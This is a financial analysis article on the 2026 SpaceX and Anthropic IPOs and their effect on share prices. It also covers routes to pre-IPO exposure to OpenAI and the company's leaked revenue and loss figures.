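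Including the underwriters' extra shares, SpaceX raised $85.7 billion and Anthropic $93.5 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Together, these sums equal about 11% of Ritter's $1.6 trillion. A $60 billion sale by OpenAI in the same year would have brought the total to 15%.

The $1.6 trillion isn't spare, which weakens this argument. Companies paid out similar amounts in earlier years, and shareholders put much of the money back into shares they already owned, often automatically. Those purchases already help support today's prices. If some of the money goes to Anthropic instead, demand for other companies' shares falls.

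Ritter also makes a more useful comparison, between the shares companies issue and the shares they retire. In recent years, buybacks and takeovers have removed more shares than companies have issued, but he said this might not be true in 2026, partly because some big technology companies had switched from buying back shares to selling them. Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian Asset Management said in the same podcast that the largest technology companies were "still repurchasing", which is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's $85 billion share sale.

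Lockups are a bigger problem for Ritter's comparison. He accepts that the market will have to absorb more shares when they end, and expects it to do so as long as companies keep retiring other shares. But SpaceX sold less than 5% of its shares, at a price that valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. Insiders won't all sell at once, but the shares they kept were worth more than US companies pay out to shareholders in a year.

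### How many new shares are too many?

Lamont is more cautious. He argues that increasing the supply of shares must eventually lower their price, as with tomatoes, but that nobody knows how large the increase has to be. In the 1990s, the number of technology company shares grew by 3% to 5% a year for several years, and prices kept rising. In most of the past 20 years, US companies have reduced their share count by about 1% a year. He therefore doubts that "a couple trillion dollars here and there" must push prices down.

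Whether 2026 looks large by this standard depends on whether one counts only the shares sold or the whole companies. The shares that SpaceX and Anthropic sold were worth about $179 billion, or 0.3% of the $67 trillion value of the S&P 500. At their offer prices, the two whole companies were worth about $3.3 trillion, or nearly 5%. Investors have had to buy only the $179 billion so far, and would have to hold the full $3.3 trillion only if every insider sold.

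The 1990s are also only partly reassuring, because technology shares crashed in 2000. *DotCom Mania* (Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, 2003) linked the crash to a record number of lockup expiries and to selling by insiders. If the paper is right, the market absorbed new internet companies well while most of their shares were locked up. Other explanations for the crash include prices that few of the companies could ever have justified.

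*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that each dollar investors move into the US stock market raises its total value by about $5. If new shares have the opposite effect, Anthropic's $93.5 billion would lower the value of other shares by roughly $470 billion, or 0.7%. That estimate is high compared with older theory, in which the effect is close to zero, but even a 0.7% fall would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

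### The market around Visa, General Motors, Meta and Alibaba

Goldman's analysts looked at share prices around the same four IPOs they had used to study mutual fund cash. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% in the month before the IPOs and rose by about 5% in the month after, according to Tickmill. The analysts concluded that giant IPOs do not cause lasting weakness in the market.

The dip and recovery don't support that conclusion by themselves, because prices would follow the same pattern if investors sold shares to raise cash and then stopped. The better evidence is that high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue, moved in a similar way. An IPO doesn't add to the supply of bonds, so a common cause such as interest rates or general optimism is more likely. This isn't conclusive, since a fund could also sell bonds to pay for shares. The analysts also found no clear sign that investors had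 sold shares in the largest companies or recent winners to make room.

Four cases are far too few to separate the effect of an IPO from other market movements. The S&P 500 commonly moves by about 4% in a month, up or down, and averaging four months still leaves about two percentage points of noise. Each of these IPOs raised about 0.15% of the index's value, so Gabaix and Koijen's estimate implies an effect of only 0.75%. An analyst would need more than a hundred such IPOs to detect that reliably.

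Companies also tend to postpone IPOs when the market looks weak, so the months around completed IPOs are not a fair sample of all months.

BNY reports that 20% of big IPOs in the past 50 years came before a market correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10%. It says the two coincide but neither causes the other. The 20% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a correction follows an ordinary month.

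### Studies with more cases

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing shares with one another. News about interest rates or the economy moves most shares together, so it has little effect on the comparison. If new shares compete for investors' money, the shares most like them should fall the most, because investors can easily sell those to buy the new ones.

Matías Braun and Borja Larrain (2009) tested this in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?*, using 254 IPOs in emerging markets. In the month of an IPO, shares that tended to move with those of the new company fell relative to other shares. The effect was stronger for large IPOs and in countries less open to foreign investors. This is consistent with supply being the cause, because local investors in a closed market have to absorb the new shares alone. It is also a reason to expect a weaker effect in the United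 States, where investors from all over the world can buy.

China offers another test because its regulator long decided which companies could list, and approved them before they sold any shares. *The Impact of IPO Approval on the Price of Existing Stocks* (Yi Li, Qian Sun and Shu Tian, 2018) found that existing shares fell in response to approvals. Nobody had paid for the new shares yet, so the expectation of more supply must have been enough to lower prices. The regulator also stopped approving IPOs during some market slumps, so the timing of approvals wasn't random.

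If American investors look ahead in the same way, much of any effect from Anthropic's IPO should have come weeks or months before its shares started trading, so share prices on 19 November alone would probably not show it.

Shares in similar companies can also fall because investors fear a rival with more money. Hung-Chia Hsu, Adam Reed and Jörg Rocholl (2010) found in *The New Game in Town* that US companies' shares fell when a competitor completed an IPO and rose when one withdrew. The companies' business results then got worse, which suggests that the fear was justified. Anthropic's $93.5 billion could hurt Google's shares in this way, but it ought to help Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. If the only cause were that investors were short of money, shares in both Google and Nvidia should fall.

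### SpaceX since June

SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares at $135. According to Rolfes, the shares closed their first day at $160.95, up 19%, and touched $225.64 within three trading days. By 23 June they had fallen as low as $147.11, 35% below that peak. They later recovered to as much as $170.86.

The first lockup release, due on 6 August, was to free about 20% of the insiders' shares, or roughly 2.5 billion. That is nearly four times as many as SpaceX sold in the IPO, so the release was potentially a bigger test of the market than the IPO. In late October the stock was at $145.23, about 5% below its close on 25 June, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). If the release went ahead as planned, either few insiders sold or buyers absorbed the shares without much trouble.

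The price then dropped to $127.44 on 27 November. It recovered to about $132 by the close on 4 December, according to the figures in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026). Investors who bought at the offer price have lost about 2%.

Some of the recent weakness may come from investors expecting insiders to sell. According to Tickmill's summary of Goldman's research, since 2017 the average newly listed stock has fallen by about 5% in the month before its lockup ends and then recovered. A standard 180-day lockup from 11 June would end on 8 December. But SpaceX is releasing its shares in stages, and most technology stocks fell in the same weeks.

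SpaceX's IPO is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that very large IPOs stop the wider market from rising. The S&P 500 reached a record high on 6 October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO*), after investors had absorbed SpaceX's IPO, Alphabet's $85 billion and a $26.5 billion US listing by the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix. The index might have risen higher still without them.

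### Anthropic falls below its offer price and recovers

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion before the extra shares. Trading began shortly before noon on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, which valued the company at just over $2 trillion. The stock closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

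Anthropic's stock lost another 8.5% on Friday 20 November. Buyers at the offer price were still ahead, but those who bought at the opening price were down by a fifth (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic's $83 IPO*). The next Tuesday the stock fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*).

It then recovered quickly. On 4 December it was trading at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

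Index funds may have helped the recovery. Intropic, a firm that analyzes index changes, estimated that passive funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, BNN Bloomberg reported. MSCI was due to add the stock to its indexes at the close on 30 November, in the middle of the recovery, and some traders probably bought beforehand.

The drop below $83 shows that a successful sale doesn't guarantee the price will hold the following week. It is only weak evidence that investors had run out of money for AI shares, because within two weeks they were paying almost 50% more for the same stock.

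### Did new shares cause the autumn sell-off?

AI shares fell sharply between early October and late November. By 20 November, Nvidia had fallen 39% and Intel 50% since the S&P 500's record high, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic published its S-1 and listed during those weeks, but the timing alone doesn't show that its IPO caused the fall.

On the day Anthropic listed, Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, said he thought investors were rearranging their portfolios to fit it in. "That money is coming from somewhere," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026). BNY had said in June that investors who couldn't buy SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic had bought shares in the big cloud companies as a substitute, and might sell them once they could buy shares in those three directly.

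But the worst days had other likely causes. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 13% in late October, on their worst day on record, after the company reported slower growth in search advertising. It also says that Amazon reported falling free cash flow, and that Intel's shares fell 29% in one day after it forecast a long slump in PC sales caused by the AI boom making memory chips so expensive. The Intel news alone took $1 trillion off the value of chip companies in a day, according to *Intel's woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* (Tom's Hardware).

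On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, chip shares fell again. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centers. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Investors also worried about financing, and the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record.

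The S&P 500 fell 2% on the day Anthropic listed. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) attributed this to fears of further interest rate rises. Traders had come to see a December rise as nearly certain. Every sector fell, and health care was one of the two worst. That would fit better with funds selling a little of everything to pay for Anthropic than with investors mainly swapping one AI stock for another.

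The amounts don't fit that explanation, though. A 2% fall in the S&P 500 is a loss of about $1.3 trillion, roughly 14 times what Anthropic raised. By the next day the index was in a correction, at least 10% below its peak. By Gabaix and Koijen's estimate, Anthropic's shares would account for 0.7 percentage points of that decline, or about a fourteenth of a 10% fall.

The timing also doesn't fit the supply explanation. Investors had known since June that Anthropic planned to list, and its public filing on 26 October was the clearest sign that the new shares were coming soon. If supply was the main concern, AI shares should have dropped on that news. Lang and Uberti report that the filing briefly cheered investors because it showed soaring revenue. The revenue news could have hidden a smaller effect from the expected supply.

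Nvidia's share price movements are hard to explain by supply. The shares fell about 14% on 20 November, when there were reports of a US accounting probe, according to Singh. They rose nearly 30% the following Monday because the company had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. The size of Anthropic's IPO did not change between those two days. On 4 December Nvidia fell 8% after Huang's Senate hearing and a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, while Anthropic's shares barely moved.

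Some investors also blamed Anthropic's IPO for falls outside the stock market. Matt Cole, chief executive of Strive, a company that holds Bitcoin, linked the currency's 25% slide to investors raising cash for the offering. Reiner (2026), in *Anthropic IPO and Bitcoin*, thinks inflation and interest rates are better explanations. Investors had withdrawn a little over $2.3 billion from Bitcoin funds in two weeks, enough to buy less than 3% of Anthropic's offering.

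New supply may still have contributed to the autumn decline, most plausibly in the shares of the big cloud companies that investors had held as a substitute. James Reilly of the research firm Capital Economics noted that shares in different parts of the AI industry no longer move together. This could be because investors were switching from one part to another, or because they had decided that Anthropic would do well and chipmakers would not. The other causes are large enough to account for most of the decline.

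### A warning sign rather than a cause

Share prices could fall after a wave of IPOs even if the new shares had no effect on them. Companies like to sell shares when prices are high, and high prices often come down. For this reason, Lamont calls a wave of IPOs a symptom of an overvalued market. He says this signal worked well in 2021, but warns that a wave can last for years, as it did in Japan and in the 1990s. An investor who sells at the first sign of one may therefore be much too early.

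Ritter agrees that low returns have tended to follow heavy issuance. He adds that the signal, like most such indicators, is right about 52% of the time, which makes it nearly useless for deciding when to sell.

In July neither Ritter nor Lamont thought 2026 was a true IPO wave. Ritter noted that few companies were going public, even though they were raising record sums. Lamont said one giant IPO wasn't enough, since about five companies had listed every week in the great waves. Lamont also looks at how far prices jump on the first day. The usual rise is 15% to 20%, with much larger jumps in 1999 and 2021. SpaceX rose 19% and Anthropic 17%, so neither suggests the euphoria he worries about. But the amounts raised have grown since he spoke. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised more than the $160 billion Goldman had expected from about 100 IPOs in all of 2026.

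### How do buyers fare over three years?

IPO shares bought on the open market and held for three years do worse than the market on average, according to Lamont. He says this has been true for 60 years, and that the results are worse for young or unprofitable companies and for those that list during a wave of IPOs. He advises waiting one to three years before buying, except for investors who can get shares at the offer price, since they usually gain on the first day.

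Ritter's research suggests that size matters a lot. Companies with less than $100 million of annual revenue have done worse than the market, decade after decade. Larger ones have roughly matched it, measured from the end of the first day of trading. Small companies can lower the average if they make up a big part of the sample, so the two men's figures don't necessarily conflict.

They do seem to disagree about companies that lose money. Lamont thinks unprofitable IPOs are generally more overpriced, while Ritter says that among technology companies, profitability is a poor guide to long-run returns. This matters for OpenAI, which is losing billions of dollars a quarter. Ritter's size rule is encouraging for OpenAI's future shareholders, because the company's revenue run rate of about $50 billion is 500 times his threshold. But the rule doesn't help much in judging whether $1 trillion is too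 high a price, because it puts OpenAI in the same group as a software company with $100 million of revenue, and hardly any company in past data listed at a value close to $1 trillion.

Interest rates might matter too. BNY found that since 1980 the average IPO has returned 5% in the 12 months after its first day, but between -5% and +5% when the Federal Reserve was raising rates. These returns are not relative to the market, so the difference may only reflect that most shares do worse when rates rise.

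It is far too early to apply a three-year test to SpaceX or Anthropic. Their returns up to 4 December do show how much the purchase price matters:

| Bought at | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | -2% | +45% |
| First-day close | -18% | +24% |
| SpaceX's June peak, Anthropic's opening price | -41% | +8% |

Someone who followed Lamont's advice and stayed out of SpaceX in June could now buy the shares for 18% less than at the first day's close. With Anthropic, waiting saved money only for investors who bought during a few days in late November, when the shares cost less than the offer price. In December, they cost about 24% more than on the first day.

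## How do investors get exposure to OpenAI before it lists?

Investors who expect OpenAI's shares to jump on the first day of trading have a reason to buy before the IPO. They can buy shares privately from employees and early backers, or join a vehicle that holds shares for a group. Anyone with a brokerage account can also buy shares in a fund or listed company that owns a stake. With most of these routes, the investor doesn't own OpenAI shares directly but has a claim on someone who owns them, or who claims to own them.

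### Buying from employees and early backers

A buyer becomes an OpenAI shareholder only by purchasing shares directly from an existing holder on the secondary market. In a notice about unauthorized deals, OpenAI (2025) states that nobody may transfer its shares, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any transfer without consent is void. The law firm Taft explains in *So You Bought Anthropic Secondary Shares* that private companies often also have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares before an outsider can.

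Buyers also need a lot of money. In September 2026, between $500,000 and $1 million was probably enough to buy into OpenAI, while Anthropic buyers needed at least $25 million, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*. Selling is hard too, because a resale needs OpenAI's consent again and the buyer would probably be subject to the lockup after an IPO.

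Some sellers instead offer a forward contract, in which the buyer pays now and the seller promises to hand over the shares later, typically after the IPO. The buyer depends on the seller to keep that promise, even if the shares are by then worth several times what the buyer paid. OpenAI's notice also covers these contracts.

### Special-purpose vehicles

A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company or partnership that exists to hold one investment. Investors own interests in the SPV, which owns the OpenAI shares. They normally have no vote at OpenAI and no right to see its accounts, and they rely on the SPV's manager to sell the shares or distribute them after an IPO.

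OpenAI concedes that not every offer of exposure to its shares is a problem. Thrive Capital, one of its main backers, created a vehicle in 2024 to invest in the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*. But OpenAI warns that an unauthorized deal may invalidate the underlying shares, leaving the deal with "no economic value" for the buyer.

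The notice states OpenAI's position, which a court might not fully uphold. For example, if OpenAI had approved the vehicle's purchase and an investor later sold an interest in the vehicle, OpenAI would have a weaker case for canceling the shares. But the investors would have to pay to sue a company with billions of dollars.

Case Western Reserve law professor Anat Alon-Beck argues in *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that AI companies tolerated special purpose vehicles while they were useful. US law requires a private company to report publicly once it has too many "holders of record", generally 2,000, and a vehicle with hundreds of investors can count as one holder. Alon-Beck sees warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic on 11 May 2026 as a cleanup before their IPOs, and writes that Anthropic went further by calling unapproved deals "void".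 But OpenAI's notice used the same word, and it dates from July 2025, before there was much talk of a listing.

### What the fees cost

Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into a vehicle that charges a 5% entry fee and keeps 20% of the profits, a charge known as carry. The manager takes $5,000 and buys $95,000 of OpenAI shares. If the manager then takes carry on any gain above $95,000, the investor breaks even when the share price has risen by r, where

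95,000 × (1 + 0.8 × r) = 100,000

This makes r about 6.6%. If the vehicle bought at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI has to be worth about $908 billion before the investor gains anything, assuming the company issues no new shares.

| Rise in OpenAI's share price | Value of the shares | Carry | Investor receives | Investor's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $95,000 | $0 | $95,000 | -5% |
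| 6.6% | $101,250 | $1,250 | $100,000 | 0% |
| 25% | $118,750 | $4,750 | $114,000 | 14% |
| 50% | $142,500 | $9,500 | $133,000 | 33% |
| 100% | $190,000 | $19,000 | $171,000 | 71% |

If OpenAI sells new shares, its valuation has to rise further for an existing investor to make the same return. If it listed at $1 trillion, including $60 billion it had just raised, the existing shares would be worth $940 billion. The valuation would have risen by 17% since March, but the share price would have risen by only 10%, and the investor would have made less than 3%.

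Some vehicles own an interest in another vehicle instead of OpenAI shares. If both charge these fees, the share price has to rise by about 15% before the investor breaks even. That would value OpenAI at about $980 billion, close to Altman's $1 trillion.

### Funds and tokens

Listed funds are easier to buy. The Inquirer reports that Destiny100, whose fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange, bought OpenAI and Anthropic shares on the secondary market. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* says that Robinhood Ventures, part of the broker Robinhood, also bought exposure to OpenAI, though the same summary misstates OpenAI's valuation.

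Investors can buy shares in a fund that holds OpenAI, but those shares can trade far above the value of the fund's holdings. If a fund has a fifth of its assets in OpenAI and trades at a 50% premium, an investor who pays $150 gets $20 of OpenAI and $80 of other companies. If the premium disappears, the investor loses a third of the money even if the fund's holdings keep their value. That could easily happen when OpenAI lists, because investors could then buy its shares directly.

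Semi-liquid funds avoid the premium because investors buy and sell at the fund's own estimate of its assets' value. But such a fund typically buys back only about 5% of its shares each quarter. If investors ask to sell more than that, each can sell only part of what they requested.

Tokens usually add another layer between the investor and the shares. Sacra's *Legal Risks for Tokenized SPVs* explains that token platforms typically put private shares into an SPV and sell digital claims on it, so the token holder never appears on the company's list of shareholders. If OpenAI successfully challenged the transfer to the SPV, the token could lose its backing. Other tokens only track an estimate of OpenAI's value, so the holder has a bet with the issuer that isn't linked to any shares.

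### $600 million of shares without a buyer

In spring 2026, buyers on the secondary market preferred Anthropic to OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (Parmar, Bloomberg, 1 April 2026) reports that about six institutional investors had asked the broker Next Round Capital to sell roughly $600 million of OpenAI shares. The broker's founder, Ken Smythe, said he couldn't find a buyer among hundreds of institutions. Buyers had told him they had $2 billion ready to invest in Anthropic.

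"No taker" probably meant that nobody would pay the price the sellers wanted. Next Round also saw bids valuing OpenAI at about $765 billion, 10% below the latest funding round, so the sellers could perhaps have sold some shares at a discount. The $600 million figure comes from one broker, but two other platforms, Augment and Hiive, also reported record demand for Anthropic.

The story seems odd given that OpenAI had announced the day before that it had completed a $122 billion round. Parmar's explanation is that companies often invite existing investors into a new round, and an investor who doesn't want to upset the founders by refusing can buy in and then sell some shares on the secondary market.

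The price was also high for investors counting on an IPO. One investor who had backed both companies said buying into the $852 billion round made sense only if you assumed a listing at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors*. Altman was aiming for a lower IPO valuation of $1 trillion.

Parmar reports that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were offering OpenAI shares to wealthy clients without carry, while Goldman charged its usual carry on Anthropic, often 15% to 20% of profits. If the shares gain 25%, avoiding a 20% carry saves an investor 5% of the amount invested. OpenAI said it had chosen zero fees to compete with expensive brokers, so the waiver is weaker evidence of weak demand than the low bids are. Still, a company with many waiting buyers would have had less need to offer it.

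### Prices since April

Demand for OpenAI shares recovered over the summer. Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets*, published in July, cites a valuation estimate of $933 billion from Caplight, a platform that tracks private share trades. That was 20% more than three months earlier, which implies about $780 billion in April, close to the bids at Next Round. Traders attributed the renewed interest to new models and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. There were still five buyers seeking Anthropic shares for every two seeking OpenAI shares.

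| When (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | $765 billion | $600 billion | Bids at brokers |
| July | $933 billion | $1.2 trillion | Secondary market estimates |
| August | $852 billion | | OpenAI's purchase from employees |
| Early September | | $1.3–1.4 trillion | Secondary market estimates |
| November | $1.25 trillion | about $1.5 trillion | New shares (Anthropic's in its IPO) |

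These figures are rough because the market is fragmented and a quoted valuation may rest on a few trades. The November price for OpenAI comes from its autumn funding round, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. OpenAI had first sought a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

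In early September, Clara Vydyanath of the investment firm Underline Capital told Garfinkle that OpenAI felt underpriced and Anthropic overpriced. The claim about OpenAI looks reasonable after November, but the one about Anthropic has held up badly so far, since Anthropic's market capitalization is now above $2 trillion.

### The employee sale at $852 billion

OpenAI's planned employee share sale went ahead in August. Current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares at the $852 billion valuation, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI bought the shares itself with money from its own balance sheet and no outside investors, according to 赵's *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*.

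Outside investors had bought shares in earlier sales. In October 2025, employees sold $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation to investors including SoftBank and the mutual fund manager T. Rowe Price, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). OpenAI had approved $10.3 billion for that sale, so employees chose to keep about a third of what they could have sold. Some may have expected the price to rise, as it later did.

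The price of the 2026 sale turned out to be much less informative than a stock's closing price, though in July Rolfes had expected investors to watch it like one. OpenAI set the price and paid it, so the sale didn't show what anyone else would pay. Caplight's July estimate was already about 9% higher. Employees may have sold anyway because they needed cash or had taxes to pay, and because they couldn't easily get OpenAI's permission to sell elsewhere.

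On paper, the purchase was good for the remaining shareholders, because the shares OpenAI bought for $7 billion would be worth more than $10 billion at the November valuation. But the $7 billion is also nearly two-thirds of the $11 billion OpenAI then raised.

### SoftBank as a proxy

Investors who want an investment they can sell at any time can buy shares in a listed company with an OpenAI stake. Rolfes calls SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, the most direct of these proxies. On 26 June, after reports that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 IPO, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in Tokyo.

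A shareholder in a proxy owns part of everything the company has, minus its debts, so the 13% fall in the share price doesn't mean investors had cut their estimate of OpenAI's value by 13%. The table shows how a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would affect three invented companies that each hold a $100 billion stake in it.

| Company | Other assets | Debt | Value left for shareholders | Effect of a 10% fall in OpenAI |
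|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large business, no debt | $1,900 billion | $0 | $2,000 billion | -0.5% |
| Investment group, some debt | $100 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | -6.7% |
| Investment group, heavy debt | $100 billion | $120 billion | $80 billion | -12.5% |

If SoftBank resembled the second company, a 13% fall would imply that OpenAI had lost nearly 20% of its value, compared with only about 10% if SoftBank resembled the third.

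Rolfes thinks the drop measured how much value investors had attached to a 2026 listing. It probably did in part, but a delay alone should have caused a smaller drop. For investors who want a 15% annual return, $1 trillion that arrives nine months late is worth about 10% less today, which would lower the second company's share price by less than 7%. SoftBank has also borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI. Listed shares would be easier to sell or borrow against, so a delay could make investors worry about SoftBank's debts. Technology stocks were also volatile that week.

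Microsoft is closer to the first company. It owns a large OpenAI stake, but an investor who buys Microsoft shares is mostly buying its software and cloud business. Microsoft also sells OpenAI computing power. If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft could lose sales as well as part of the value of its stake, and its shares might fall by more than the table suggests.

A proxy's price can also move for reasons specific to that proxy. Traders who think OpenAI is overvalued can't easily bet against its private shares, so some may bet against SoftBank instead.

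### Betting on the date

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet on when a company will list. A typical contract pays $1 if the company lists by a given date and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. The buyer owns no part of OpenAI and gains nothing if its value rises.

Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?* had contracts with different deadlines, whose prices together give a rough idea of when traders expect a listing. If a contract for a listing by 1 January cost 10 cents and one for a listing by 1 March cost 40 cents, traders would be putting the chance of a listing in January or February at about 30%.

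On 13 July, Rolfes put the market's probability for a 2027 listing at roughly 60%, based on contracts with those two deadlines. It isn't entirely clear whether he meant a listing in early 2027 or just no listing in 2026. He thought the chance of a delay was higher. On 14 September, Kalshi traders strongly favored Anthropic to list before OpenAI (McIntyre, 2026, *Anthropic Will Have IPO Before OpenAI Kalshi Says*), and Anthropic did list first.

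On 19 October, Kalshi traders gave Anthropic a 75% chance of officially announcing an IPO in 2026. It was the only one of 23 companies above 50%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026). Anthropic's public filing a week later gave fund managers a much clearer signal than those odds.

The outcome of these contracts can depend on their exact wording. Anthropic had announced its confidential filing in June, yet the October contract was still open, so "official announcement" must have meant something narrower. Valuation contracts can be even more sensitive to wording. In early November, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance to a range of $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion. Anthropic's offer price then valued it at about $1.5 trillion and its first-day close at about $1.75 trillion, close to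 the two ends of that range. Whether those traders won could depend on which price the rules used and how they counted the shares.

The quoted probability of 65.5% also leaves out the cost of trading. It was the midpoint between the 68.3-cent price of a "yes" on that range and the 62.7 cents implied by the 37.3-cent price of a "no". Buying both a "yes" and a "no" cost $1.056 for a certain payout of $1.

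Trading in all the valuation contracts had totaled about $319,000. A few confident people can move the price in a market that small, and a fund that has set aside $50 million for OpenAI's IPO couldn't use the contracts to hedge against another delay.

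## What is OpenAI worth to a buyer of its shares?

OpenAI sold shares to private investors at valuations of $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in the autumn. A fund manager deciding what to pay in an IPO would normally start from the company's accounts, but OpenAI has not published any. Almost everything outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks, and the only leaked figures that were audited are for 2024 and 2025.

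### Revenue and losses

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI's audited statements. Zitron is a harsh critic of the AI industry, but the Financial Times verified the documents. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for research and development. That left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI beat its internal revenue target of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

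The eightfold increase in Zitron's title refers to OpenAI's net loss, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. Much of that loss came from a $41.55 billion noncash charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, which are rights to receive shares. The operating loss, a better guide to the business, grew 2.4 times while revenue grew 3.5 times.

The only figures for 2026 are unaudited. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarizes what OpenAI told investors on 10 November about the third quarter.

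| Figure | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited, leaked |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.92 billion | Audited, leaked |
| Cash burn, 2025 | about $8 billion | Leaked |
| Monthly revenue, March 2026 | about $2 billion | Stated by OpenAI |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | Leaked |
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | Leaked |
| Adjusted operating loss, second quarter | $10.1 billion | Leaked |
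| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | Told to investors, leaked |
| Adjusted operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | Told to investors, leaked |
| Revenue run rate, end of November | about $50 billion | Leaked |
| Expected cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | Leaked |
| Money on the balance sheet, December | $130 billion | Leaked (one person) |

The adjusted loss leaves out the shares OpenAI gives employees as pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including them brings the full operating loss to $13.5 billion. Paying employees in shares saves cash but reduces other shareholders' stake in the company, so a buyer should count it. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, $2.6 billion a quarter would give employees about 0.8% of the company a year.

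### A run rate that stopped growing

A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own, but according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

That method may overstate the result. A run rate of $50 billion at the end of September implies about $4.2 billion of revenue in that month. Since the whole quarter brought in $10 billion, July and August together must have brought in only $5.8 billion, an average of $2.9 billion a month. New models and steep price cuts might explain such a jump, but it is very large for a single month.

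The run rate was still about $50 billion two months later, roughly 20% below OpenAI's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini. The target must have been a little over $60 billion. The Journal's sources blamed the shortfall partly on the poor reception of the company's latest model, GPT-6.2.

OpenAI can still reach its 2026 forecast of $35 billion in revenue. If the run rate stays flat, revenue will be about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and $34.9 billion for the year.

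The forecast for 2027 is much harder to reach. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. If the run rate starts the year at $50 billion, it would have to grow by about 12% every month and end the year near $190 billion. That looks optimistic after two months without growth.

### Why do the operating loss and the cash burn differ?

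The operating loss includes costs in the period they belong to, regardless of when the company pays them, while cash burn counts money when it is paid out. If OpenAI pays $10 billion for servers that last five years and gives employees $2 billion of shares, it burns $10 billion. Its operating loss for the first year rises by $4 billion, with $2 billion for the shares and $2 billion for a fifth of the servers' cost.

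OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was about $13 billion larger than its cash burn. Rolfes attributes most of the difference to non-cash costs. Unpaid bills probably contributed too. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion that year, mostly for computing power, and OpenAI still owed it $3.64 billion at the end of December.

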